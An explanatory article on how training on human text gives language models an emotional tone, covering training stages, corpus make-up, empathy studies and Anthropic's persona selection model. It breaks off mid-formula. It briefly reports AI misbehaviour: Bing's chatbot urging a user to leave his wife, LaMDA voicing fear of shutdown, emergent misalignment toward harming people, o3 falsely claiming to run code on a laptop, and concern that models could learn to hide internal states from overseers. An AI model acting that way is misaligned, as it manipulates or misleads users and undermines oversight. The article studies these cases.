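# Human emotional tone in language models: how training on human text produces it and whether it can be removed

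## What is emotional tone in a model's output, and what text do models learn from?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Their writing often has an emotional tone. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 replies sympathetically to a user who says "Everything is just terrible right now." Other assistants respond similarly when a user mentions a bereavement or a lost job, saying they are sorry and asking what happened. They also apologise for mistakes, sound pleased when a program finally runs, and sometimes sound irritable.

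Humans wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and a model that learns to imitate human writing picks up the outward signs of feeling along with the grammar. People often confuse this claim about where the tone comes from with the claim that a developer might have to remove emotional text from the training data to suppress it. The second claim does not follow from the first, because an instruction or a little further training may be enough to suppress a habit learned from the data.

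Deliberate training by companies also explains some of the warmth in models' output. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* grants that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, but argues that human-like behaviour is the default and would appear without such efforts.

### Expressing, representing and feeling

Emotional tone is the feeling a text expresses through its words and style, whether or not the writer feels it. A condolence card has a sad tone even if the person who wrote it was not sad.

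Expressing an emotion in this sense differs from representing the concept of it, which means having an internal state that stands for sadness or anger, for example, and that the system can use. A system can do either without the other. A recorded railway announcement can express regret for a delay without any internal state that stands for regret. A program that sorts customer letters and prints the word "angry" has a crude representation of anger but doesn't express any. Feeling an emotion differs from both because it requires subjective experience.

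In the exchange about everything being terrible, the warm words in the reply are emotional expression. Anthropic also found that a pattern inside the model associated with the concept "loving" became active before and during the reply, which is evidence of representation. As Anthropic says, neither observation settles whether the model felt anything. Both claims about training data concern only expression and representation, so they could be true or false of a system with no experience.

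### From raw text to an assistant

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Its basic task is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. After "I'm so sorry for your", a trained model gives "loss" a high probability because people tend to finish the phrase that way. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

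Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model practises this prediction on a vast body of text. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

a sum that grows whenever the model gives a low probability to the token that really came next. Nothing in the formula mentions emotion. It rewards a good guess about an insult exactly as it rewards a good guess about a line of code.

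Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. If it is given the first half of a furious hotel review, it will write a furious second half. If it is given a question, it may answer, or it may write five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the same next-token prediction task using a much smaller set of example conversations with good replies. Developers format these as dialogues between a user and an assistant, so the model learns to write the lines of one particular character.

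Next, the model learns from human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of reply they chose. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fine-tunes the model directly on these pairs to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Many developers now have other models supply some or all of the comparisons. If the judges, whether people or models, prefer kind replies to curt ones, this stage will make the model's replies kinder even if nobody has written a rule about kindness.

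These stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data as well as its models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter second stage added 100 billion more, and the team deliberately included some instruction data in it, so even an Olmo base model has seen a little assistant-style text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 procedure, reports 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs for post-training. If the fine-tuning examples averaged a thousand tokens each (a guess, for scale), they would total about 2 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the pretraining text. About 300,000 of the fine-tuning examples come from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT.

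### What the pretraining text contains

The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish a comparable breakdown of their data, so the documented figures come from open corpora.

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) built the Pile, an early training corpus of 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 named sources, and were unusually explicit about why they chose each source. They included film and television subtitles as a source of natural dialogue that might help with screenwriting and interactive storytelling. They chose chat logs from the Ubuntu software community because live chat has a spontaneity that other social media lack, and books for long-range context and coherent storytelling. They therefore wanted human conversation and fiction in the corpus, and expected models to write better after training on them.

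Later corpora rely heavily on the open web. Ettinger and colleagues drew 76.1% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix from web pages, 13.6% from scientific PDFs and 6.89% from code, with mathematics and Wikipedia among the rest. The mix has no separate collection of novels or subtitles, so fiction and conversation are mixed in with the web pages.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 formats. Personal blogs were by far the largest, at 22.9%. The table compares some of their figures with those for the most similar sources in the Pile.

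| Kind of text | Gao and colleagues: the Pile | Wettig and colleagues: web corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | no separate source | 22.9% |
| News articles | no separate source | 9.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 0.6% (Hacker News) | 8.3% |
| Question-and-answer sites | 5.1% (Stack Exchange) | 0.8% |
| Subtitles and transcripts | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Live chat logs | 0.9% | no separate category |
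| Books; creative writing | 15.0% (three book collections, partly non-fiction) | 1.9% |
| Code and technical documentation | 7.6% (GitHub) | 0.6% |
| Reference works | 1.5% (Wikipedia) | 3.6% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because more than a quarter of the Pile is general web text, which includes blogs and news.

Comments, transcripts and question-and-answer pages make up 11.6% of the web corpus, but this figure could overestimate or underestimate how much dialogue a model reads. Each page got one label, for its most prominent format, so a short story that is nine-tenths conversation counts as creative writing, and a blog post that reproduces an argument counts as a blog. Conversely, a page labelled as a transcript may be a lecture by one person. The labels are also approximate, because a large model labelled a sample and a small classifier learned to copy its labels. On the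 pages where the large model was confident, the two agreed on format 91.8% of the time.

Dialogue is a poor proxy for emotional text. Personal blogs are mostly monologue, but they probably contain more complaint, grief and enthusiasm than a forum thread about printer drivers.

Developers already change these proportions, usually for reasons that have nothing to do with emotion. Wettig and colleagues examined two popular quality filters. One scores pages for educational value, and it cut comment sections from 8.3% to 4.4% of the corpus and blogs from 22.9% to 16.2%. The other favours text that resembles a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations. It raised comment sections to 12.4% and nearly tripled creative writing, to 5.4%. The researchers tested the resulting models on knowledge and common-sense questions, so the filters' effect on tone is unknown.

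### Chatbots trained on dialogue

The first neural chatbots of the current kind were trained much more heavily on conversation. Microsoft's DialoGPT, released in 2019, used the design of GPT-2, an existing model, and was trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit comment threads. Google's Meena followed in January 2020, trained on about 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Google's stated aim was a human-like chatbot. Its judges scored whether Meena's replies made sense and were specific to the conversation, but not whether they were warm. Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people.

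LaMDA, which Google announced in 2021, was much larger, and half of its pretraining data was dialogue from public forums. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing it, said publicly that he believed it was sentient. His evidence included passages in which the model wrote that it feared being turned off. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. A model trained on that much forum conversation would probably produce such passages when asked about its fears, whatever was happening inside it.

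In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chat mode in its search engine, Bing, to testers. It ran on an early version of GPT-4. Within days, users were posting transcripts in which the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and scolded the person who corrected it. Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, published a two-hour conversation in which it wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes mirrored the tone of the questions. The company first capped conversations at five turns, which made the outbursts rarer but didn't change the model. Microsoft published little about how it had trained this version, so we can't tell from the episode which stage of training caused the outbursts.

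### Who wants less of it, and who wants to keep it

One worry is that users will become attached to the model. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. Another worry is flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively agreeable, and some researchers suspect that training for warmth reduces accuracy. Emotional tone can also give the false impression that a model has feelings, as in the LaMDA affair. Anthropic warns that attributing human emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust.

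China has gone furthest in addressing such worries through law. Five government bodies issued its Interim Measures on human-like interaction services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, question-answering and educational tools. Providers may not cater excessively to users or induce emotional dependence, and may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. Fines reach RMB 200,000, roughly US$30,000, where a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. According to Xinhua, users must also be reminded when they have used a service continuously for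 more than two hours. Chinese press coverage has continued, including China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026), published on 5 November.

The Measures' omissions matter as much as their prohibitions for the two claims about training data. Providers are expected to clean their training data, label it and make it more diverse, but Latham & Watkins' summary mentions no requirement to remove emotional text. The Measures also don't ban a warm tone as such. When a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must generate calming content and encourage the person to seek help, which would be hard to do in a flat, impersonal tone.

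The companies' response was blunter than the text of the rules. *'Like my lover': Chinese users bid farewell to AI companions*, from CNA, reports that ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao announced that they were suspending their custom companion features before the deadline. Users archived their chat histories and posted their last conversations. One described a companion of more than two years as family. A regulator could read this grief as proof of the dependence it feared, but the grief is also evidence that people valued what they lost. Even Chen Liang, a legal scholar who wrote in support of the draft rules, acknowledged that human-like AI can soothe loneliness.

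Anthropic gives a different reason for caution, which concerns safety more than comfort. If internal representations of emotion influence what a model does, visible signs of them are useful to the people overseeing it. Training a model to stop showing those signs might leave the representations in place and teach the model to hide them.

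## How closely does the tone of model output match that of people?

The tone of model output could match that of people in form or in use. It matches in form if the model expresses feeling in the ways people do, such as through condolences, exclamations and complaints. It matches in use if the model also does this as often and as strongly as people do, and in the same situations. A shop assistant who wishes every customer a wonderful day expresses warmth in an ordinary way, but far more often than most people would.

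Resemblance in form is enough to support the claim that training on human text gives models a human-like tone, but social scientists who want to use models in place of human subjects need more than that.

### Ways of measuring tone

The simplest method is to count words. Researchers use a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as affection or anger, or gives each word a score, then count the words in each category or combine the scores. VADER, a widely used program, scores text from negative to positive, with extra rules for negation and capital letters. Empath counts words in 194 categories. Word counting often misclassifies sympathy. For example, a simple count would class "I'm so sorry you lost your job, that sounds awful" as gloomy, although it is a kind reply.

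An emotion classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as angry, sad and so on, so it can take the whole sentence into account. It is reliable only on text that resembles its examples. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on human writing failed to generalise to model writing, and vice versa. Models may express emotions differently from people, or the classifiers may have learned incidental habits of style. In either case, using one classifier on both kinds of text can give a misleading comparison.

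Human raters can judge what a passage conveys as a whole, but their beliefs about who wrote it affect their scores. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which people found a reply less empathic if they thought an AI had written it, regardless of who actually had.

Researchers also use language models to rate tone, which is fast and cheap, but the ratings can depend on the model they choose. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), more than 3,800 people and two generations of GPT models tried to tell human answers from machine answers. People found GPT-5's answers harder to identify than GPT-4's, whereas GPT-5 was a more accurate judge than GPT-4. The experiment tested judgements of authorship, but judgements of tone probably also depend on the model, so a study's results could change just because it used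 a newer one.

### Replies on social media

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, compared how models and people reply to social media posts. They collected 20 replies from each of 250 users of X, 492 users of a Reddit politics forum and 59 clusters of similar accounts on Bluesky, about 16,000 in all. Nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, then wrote one-sentence replies using a description of the user they were imitating. Eight were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

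The researchers trained a classifier to separate the human replies from the models' replies. Its accuracy never fell below 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. To find out which features distinguished the two, they trained a second classifier on interpretable features such as word length, emoji and sentiment. Toxicity, a score for rude or abusive language, was among the most useful features for nearly every model. Empath's counts of words by category also differed, most consistently for categories such as positive emotion, affection and optimism.

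A ranking of useful features shows that toxicity distinguishes human text from model text, but not which is more toxic. The obvious guess is that people arguing about politics are more toxic than models, since assistants express less negative emotion by default.

Better prompts narrowed the gap. The team added ten of the user's own replies as examples, then relevant earlier posts, and in some cases also fine-tuned the model. The best combination for each model typically cut the classifier's accuracy by about 10%. On X, the number of Empath categories that commonly differed fell from between 15 and 20 to seven, and only three models still contributed to the differences. Positive emotion still differed on X and Bluesky, and negative emotion still differed on Reddit.

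Pagan and colleagues conclude that emotional language is the clearest marker of machine text, but in their results with the better prompting, average word length was the strongest marker on all three platforms. Some emotional differences remained even though the models had instructions and examples to help them imitate particular people. This suggests that models don't use emotional language quite as people do, but they may still express emotion in the same forms, since a reply with the wrong amount of affection still expresses affection in a recognisably human way. Today's leading assistants are much larger than most of these models and might do better, although the one large model in the test, Llama 3.1 70B, did no better than the small ones.

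Other comparisons found that models and people differ in how positive they sound, though not always in the same direction. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared real people's answers with those of model-generated personas. Scored with a dictionary that rates the happiness of words from 1 to 9, the people's answers averaged 5.60 and the personas' answers 5.99. The personas used more positive words and fewer negative ones.

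Scientific writing doesn't fit this pattern. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more anger-related words in model text and more trust-related words, such as "confirm" and "support", in human originals. The difference in trust-related words did not replicate in a second corpus of paraphrased text. The language features together explained only 5.6% of the variation between human and model text, so the emotional differences were probably small.

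*DSIPA* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting machine text, has a model rewrite passages in a neutral tone and measures how much their sentiment changes. The sentiment of human passages changed more than that of model passages. This may be because human writing contains more emotion to remove, but models may also tend to make fewer changes to text that resembles their own.

### Grammar and the missing first person

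Grammar affects tone too, since "I was scared" sounds more personal than "the experience was one of considerable apprehension". Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, studied grammatical and rhetorical style rather than emotion. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, to continue 500-word passages of human writing for another 500 words, then compared the models' writing with people's on 66 linguistic features.

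*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises figures on how model writing differs from human writing. Instruction-tuned models, which have had post-training to follow requests, used present participial clauses ("smiling at her sister, she left") two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 1.5 to 2 times as often. A classifier choosing among six models and a human identified the author correctly 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. The models wrote in a dense, academic style even when continuing a passage from fiction or a television script.

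GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Novelists use both words to set a mood, so the models had learned this usage from human writing, but not how rare it is.

Later studies also find that models write less personally than people. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), model-written essays had half as many pronouns as essays by people and a third more adjectives. Even when models were asked to make minimal edits to existing essays, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

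*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* compared real contributions to *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, with model imitations of the same speakers. The imitations rarely used phrases like "I think", which the speakers used often, but they still came across as more authentic. A reader's sense that a text sounds human is therefore weak evidence that its language matches what people say.

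### Base models and assistants

If models get their tone from pretraining text, base models should write more like people than assistants do, because post-training moves a model away from simply imitating its data. The evidence on overall style supports this. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to tell from people. The journal version of *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart and colleagues, 2025) reports that instruction-tuned models differ more from human writers than base models do, and that the differences persist in larger models.

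*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that training on people's preferences did not by itself make a model's behaviour more human-like, and sometimes made it less so. The assistants' answers were longer and less varied than people's. Fine-tuning them directly on human answers brought both closer to human levels. A DPO variant that treated human answers as the preferred ones had smaller or inconsistent effects. People can prefer answers that few people would write, so training on their preferences needn't produce human-like text.

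The evidence is weaker for emotional tone. The base model Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the hardest to detect in Pagan and colleagues' first test, yet they were also among the models that differed from human text in the most Empath categories. Both were among the three models that still differed on X after better prompting. This may be because base models follow instructions poorly and drift off the subject, and Empath counts topics such as business and politics as well as emotions. Whatever the reason, a base model can be harder to detect without matching people's emotional language more closely.

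### Replies to people in distress

Gueorguieva and colleagues compared how people and models reply to someone who asks for support. They began with 101 Reddit posts, 290 replies by freelancers with a background in psychology, and 303 replies by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5. Human annotators marked each phrase that used one of ten tactics, such as validating the person's feelings, paraphrasing what they said or giving advice. A separate group rated how empathic the replies were.

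| Measure | People | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Average empathy rating | 3.71 | 4.14 to 4.20 |
| Replies that paraphrase the post | 91.0% | 97.0% to 100% |
| Replies that give advice | 88.6% | 89.1% to 99.0% |
| Replies that mention a similar experience of the writer's own | 17.2% | 0% |
| Replies that match the short template | 61.0% | 88.0% to 92.1% |

The models favoured the same tactics as the freelancers. When the researchers ranked the tactics by how common they were, each model's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with the freelancers' ranking, where 1 would be an identical order. This is strong evidence that the models' output resembles the freelancers' in form, and the researchers say the resemblance is unsurprising because models learn from human text.

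The order of the tactics was much more uniform in the models' replies. The researchers wrote each reply as a string of letters, one per tactic, and searched for patterns. The short template in the table is

`X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

where X is an expression of feeling, P is paraphrasing, V is validation, E is encouragement, A is advice and I is information. A question mark makes an element optional, and a plus sign allows a run of one or more tactics from the brackets. A matching reply might say how sorry the writer is, restate the problem, call the person's reaction understandable and then suggest what to do. A longer version of the template matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and accounted for 81% to 92% of the text in those replies.

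Some of this uniformity could come from the set-up, since the models had a 150-word limit and the people had none. The models share the pattern even though their prose differs. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews by six models formed separate clusters when the researchers mapped their writing style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) argues that a model whose text varies much less than people's has failed to simulate human language. By that standard, sympathetic replies can each be convincing but, as a group, still not resemble human writing.

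The choice of human comparison group is also a problem. In a second study, Gueorguieva and colleagues compared newer models with 1,000 highly rated Reddit comments. The commenters described similar experiences of their own in 68.2% of replies, compared with 17.2% for the freelancers. The two human groups' use of tactics correlated at only 0.37, while each newer model's correlated with its predecessor's at 0.85 or higher. A model could therefore write like the freelancers and still sound wrong on a forum where people support each other by sharing their own troubles.

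Readers generally find AI replies more empathic than human ones. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a review in which all 19 measured effects favoured the AI replies. In one comparison of live conversations, however, users rated chatbots as less empathic than human partners, even though they rated the quality of the chatbot conversations higher.

An experiment in Korean examined whether models adjust their warmth to the relationship between speakers. Forty native speakers and a range of models chose replies for 12 situations, such as a father's retirement or a close friend's disappointment in love. People tended to choose longer replies between parents and children and shorter ones between close friends. Most models chose the longest and most effusive reply more often than people did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices correlated best with people's, at 0.52, compared with 0.12 for GPT-4o. But a model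 had written the longest option, so other models may have chosen it for its length or style rather than its warmth.

### Inducing a mood

Psychologists sometimes create a mood in volunteers, for example by having them read something distressing, and then measure the effects. The same procedure can test whether a model's tone changes with the situation as a person's would. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 traumatic stories and found that its answers then indicated more anxiety. Mindfulness exercises lowered the anxiety, but not to its original level.

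Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues extended the approach to six models in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. TU Dresden's account of the work, *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), describes standard prompts used to induce seven states: anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress. The researchers scored the models' responses on rating scales, then tried to reduce the induced state with exercises such as controlled breathing. They also found that after a sadness prompt, a model tended to complete sentences more negatively, a bias known from research on depression.

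Wekenborg told Nautilus (*Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?*, 2026) that the sadness prompt raised the score for sadness but not for disgust or anger. This is some evidence that models match emotions to situations, since a model whose output became gloomy after any unpleasant text would have scored higher on all three. Smaller models' scores were usually harder to change.

The ratings are less informative than they look. Psychologists designed the scales for people reporting their own feelings, and a model that has just processed a sad passage may give a high score because the context suggests that answer. Wekenborg told Nautilus that the models might simply recognise the study design. The sentence-completion test avoids part of this problem because it relies on the model's wording instead of a rating.

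However, neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* that the researchers ran that test on only one model. He also considers five runs per condition too few to support some of the striking percentages. After the breathing exercise, sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels. But the exercise lowered the scores much more than a neutral text did, so the induced states weren't simply fading as the conversation went on.

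These experiments show that a model's output can move in the same direction as a person's would, but they give little indication of whether it moves as far. The Dresden team did not hold ordinary conversations with the models after inducing a mood, so it is unclear how much of the change would appear in replies to users.

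## Why does learning to predict human text produce human emotional tone?

Pretraining rewards a model for giving kind words a high probability wherever people tend to write them. This is enough to produce an emotional tone, even though pretraining doesn't reward the model for being kind.

The loss in the first section adds up $-\log p$ for every token in a document. Its average over all the ways people continue a particular context $c$ is the cross-entropy loss,

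$$H(p, q) = -\sum_k p(k \mid c)\,\log_2 q(k \mid c),$$

where $p(k \mid c)$ is the share of people who continue with $k$ and $q(k \mid c)$ is the probability the model gives to $k$. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people reply to a forum post that reads "my dog died". Eighty replies are sympathetic. The other twenty are something else, such as a joke or a question about the vet's bill. If we treat the tone of the reply as a single choice, a model that gives sympathy a probability of 80% pays an average of

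$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits.}$$

A model that gives sympathy a probability of only 5% has an average loss of 3.47 bits per reply. A model that gives sympathy a probability near 100% also has a higher loss than necessary, because it gives the other twenty replies very low probability.

| Model's probability of sympathy | Cost of a sympathetic reply | Cost of any other reply | Average cost |
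|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.32 bits | 0.07 bits | 3.47 bits |
| 80% | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 99% | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 1.34 bits |

The average loss is lowest when the model's probability of a sympathetic reply equals the share of human replies that are sympathetic. Training approaches this point through many small corrections. In the simplest case, a single adjustable score sets the probability $q$ of sympathy. If 80 of 100 replies in the data are sympathetic, each of them pushes the score up in proportion to $1-q$, and each of the other 20 pushes it down in proportion to $q$. When $q$ is 0.05, the upward pushes total $80 \times 0.95 = 76$ and the downward pushes total $20 \times 0.05 = 1$, so the model moves quickly towards sympathy. The pushes balance when $80(1-q) = 20q$, which gives $q = 0.8$.

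The same process teaches a neutral tone in other contexts. Suppose only one repair manual in 100 follows the sentence "The pump has stopped" with sympathy. A model that predicts sympathy with 1% probability has an average loss of 0.08 bits. A model that still predicts the 80% it learned from the dog owner's forum has an average loss of 2.30 bits. Training therefore pushes the model towards a different tone for each kind of context.

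Real models predict tokens rather than tones, but the argument still holds because the loss for a whole reply is the sum of the losses for its tokens. A model that assigns low probability to sympathy will have a higher loss somewhere in a sympathetic reply, probably in the first few words. After "Oh no, I'm so", the word "sorry" adds very little loss.

This argument describes the lowest possible loss, which a real model only approaches, and the model matches only the people whose writing is in the training data. The argument also implies that one reply in five to the dog owner will be unsympathetic. Assistants rarely behave like that, and their sympathetic replies follow a template more often than people's do, as the previous section described. The loss explains why a base model writes sympathetically at all, but not why an assistant does so almost every time.

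### Predicting the writer as well as the words

The best prediction of what someone will write next often depends on their mood. For example, a customer may have written to a shop three times about a missing parcel. If she is frustrated, her next sentence might be "Does anyone read these emails?" If the parcel has just arrived and she is satisfied, she will probably write something like "Thanks for sorting this out."

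Suppose half of such customers are frustrated, and that 90% of the frustrated ones and 5% of the satisfied ones go on to complain. A model that can't tell them apart does best by assigning a complaint a probability of 47.5%, which gives an average loss of about 1.00 bit. A model that could infer each customer's mood from her earlier sentences would have an average loss of only 0.38 bits. Training therefore favours any internal processing that tracks the customer's mood, even if the data doesn't label it.

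*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes a general version of this argument. People write with particular beliefs, desires and intentions, so a model that predicts their text well must infer some of these from what they have already written. The paper's formal account leaves out emotion, but Andreas mentions it as another hidden influence on what people write.

Andreas illustrated the argument with an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believed one set of statements, type B authors believed another, and type O authors believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Each article listed ten statements by one author without giving the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles. He could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth statement with 98% accuracy. When he started the network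 in the average state for type A articles, it wrote type A statements 89% of the time.

A 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, which Andreas also describes, used real text and dealt more directly with emotional tone. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether a review was positive or negative, with 92% accuracy. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews. The network had learned to represent a writer's attitude only because this helped it predict words, and it used the same representation when writing.

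Sentiment is especially easy to learn from reviews because their main purpose is to express a judgement. It is less useful for predicting most web text, and a mood such as grief or embarrassment is harder to infer than whether someone liked a product. Andreas also cautions that models' inferences about writers are partial and often fail.

### The persona selection model

A base model can imitate many writers, but users of an assistant seem to talk to the same character each time. In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic proposed an explanation they call the persona selection model. They credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas and Murray Shanahan, who, with colleagues, described chatbots in 2023 as playing roles.

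A persona is a character that a model can simulate in text, such as a real person, a fictional detective or a robot from a film. The Assistant is the persona whose lines a model writes when it answers a user. Anthropic's account has four steps:

1. Pretraining teaches the model a wide range of personas. These give it many hypotheses about what the Assistant in a dialogue might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative.
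2. Post-training provides evidence about the Assistant. If an example shows the Assistant giving reply $y$ to message $x$, training gives more weight to the hypotheses that predict this reply and less to those that predict something else.
3. The result is still a range of possible Assistants, so chance and the earlier conversation affect which version the model simulates.
4. The character of this Assistant largely determines how the chatbot behaves, so the best way to predict its behaviour is to consider what such a character would do.

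The second step resembles Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h),$$

where $h$ is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a warm Assistant and a cold one are equally likely at first, and that the warm one is three times as likely to give a patient explanation of a programming error. After one such example, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the warm Assistant. After five, they are 243 to 1.

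None of those five examples needs to mention grief. If patient people in the pretraining text are also usually kind to the bereaved, training on patient answers about programming will make the Assistant more likely to console a dog owner. This is how a model could acquire an emotional tone that its developers did not train directly. The calculation is only an analogy, however. The researchers think a strict version of the theory, in which post-training only updates the model's beliefs about the Assistant, is probably too strong.

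Developers can create a rough assistant without any post-training. Anthropic cites a 2021 experiment in which researchers gave a base model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant, followed by a user's request. The model continued the document by writing the Assistant's next reply. At that stage, the Assistant is clearly just a character in a text. According to the persona selection model, post-training refines this character but doesn't replace it with something fundamentally different.

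Some results from fine-tuning fit this account. Models trained to write insecure code also produced text expressing a wish to harm people, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. A model trained to use archaic names for birds gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. In both cases, the training seems to have changed the model's representation of the speaker, and its other behaviour changed to match.

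The third step allows the tone to change during a conversation. Anthropic cites research in which emotional conversations moved models away from their usual Assistant persona. This may have happened in the long Bing conversations of February 2023.

The theory also predicts that training a model to deny having emotions could teach it to conceal them, and it suggests adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training data.

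### Behaviour that developers did not ask for

The researchers' most relevant evidence is that models use emotional language that post-training doesn't seem to encourage. According to Anthropic, Claude models express distress when users repeatedly ask for harmful content, and joy after solving a difficult programming problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions tended to be worse when it did. Gemini models have also expressed extreme distress over difficult programming tasks.

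The researchers say they know of no way that Claude's post-training would directly reward these expressions. The joy is weak evidence that the tone comes from human text, because human judges might prefer a cheerful reply and reward it without intending to. The distress and panic are harder to explain this way. Few judges would favour a reply that expresses despair over a bug, and training for success at a task should discourage panic that accompanies poor decisions. The most likely explanation is that the model learned these expressions from text in which people panic when things go wrong.

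A model may also learn emotional tone from earlier chatbots, whose text is now common on the web. Anthropic expects that a model would often mimic these assistants if developers did not shape its emotional expression. The tone would still be human in origin, but the model would have learned some of it second-hand.

Models also sometimes describe themselves as human. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers seem to have little reason to reward these claims. They make sense if the model fills gaps in the Assistant's character with details that would be true of a human assistant.

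The model can also fill the gaps from science fiction. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of its own private reasoning, ending with the words "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a reference to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues paperclip production at humanity's expense. This suggests that the answer came from pretraining, because post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that particular goal. The result isn't evidence that Claude wanted to make paperclips, since the wording forced it to supply some secret goal.

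In a shorter summary of the theory, Anthropic writes, "We wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like". This claim concerns human-likeness in general rather than emotional tone. A curt clerk and a writer of dry reference books are human too, so a model could lose most of its warmth and still draw entirely on human examples.

### Tracing an answer to its training passages

These arguments use a behaviour's resemblance to human text as evidence of its source. Training-data attribution is a more direct way to look for the source, by estimating which passages in the training data made a particular output more likely.

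The most direct test would be to retrain the model without each passage in turn and see what changed, but this would be impossibly expensive. In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation from statistics instead. An influence function estimates how the model's output would change if the training data contained slightly more of a given passage. For a passage $z$ and an output score $f$, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, the classical formula is

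$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta).$$

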